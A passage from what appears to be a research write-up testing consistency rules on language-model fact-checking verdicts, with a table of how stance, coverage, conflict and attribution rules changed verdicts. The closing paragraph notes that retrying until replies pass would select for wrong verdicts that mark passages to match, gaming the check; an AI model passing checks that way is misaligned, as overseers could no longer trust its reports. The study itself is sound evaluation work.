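- Coverage: for "supported", the model must report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- Conflict: if passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict requires passages on both sides.
- Attribution: if the claim contains a word such as "said" or "announced", a second request to the model checks whether the evidence establishes who said what and when.

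With the annotated evidence supplied, the rules changed 24 of a 9-billion-parameter model's verdicts on 293 claims.

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Overall, the rules lowered accuracy. On the 100 AVeriTeC claims, the number of correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65, one fewer than a program would get by always answering "refuted". On the two sets of Wikipedia claims, the rules made almost no difference. Most of the loss came from the attribution rule, which has little to do with whether a verdict and its explanation agree. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered this rule because "states" was mistaken for a verb of speaking. Without that rule, the others corrected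 four verdicts and made three correct ones wrong.

The effect also depends on the model. When ten models judged identical evidence without the attribution rule, the other three rules made 57 correct verdicts wrong and corrected 22 wrong ones. One model gained four correct verdicts overall, while another lost fifteen, mostly because it tended to report low coverage even when its verdict was "supported".

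Only the stance rule targets agreement between the label and the explanation. It caught the Labor Day reply, whose reasoning reached "refuted" but whose verdict field contained "supported". Abstaining was a poor repair because the reasoning was right. Taking the verdict from the passages the model had marked would have given the correct answer in all five replies of this kind where the model had complete evidence. The same repair would have worked for 19 of the 27 contradictory replies from the ten models.

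Replacing the verdict can create a new mismatch. If the system changes the verdict to "not enough information" but keeps the model's original reasoning, the reader of the Labor Day reply still sees an argument that the evidence refutes the claim. A developer would have to rewrite the explanation or tell the reader that the system overruled the model's verdict.

These rules don't train the model, so they don't pressure it to rationalize. But they check only fields that the model fills in itself, so a wrong verdict passes if the model has misread a passage in a way that supports it. If a developer had the model retry until a reply passed, the system would start to select for such mistakes, since a wrong verdict would pass once the model marked a passage to match it.
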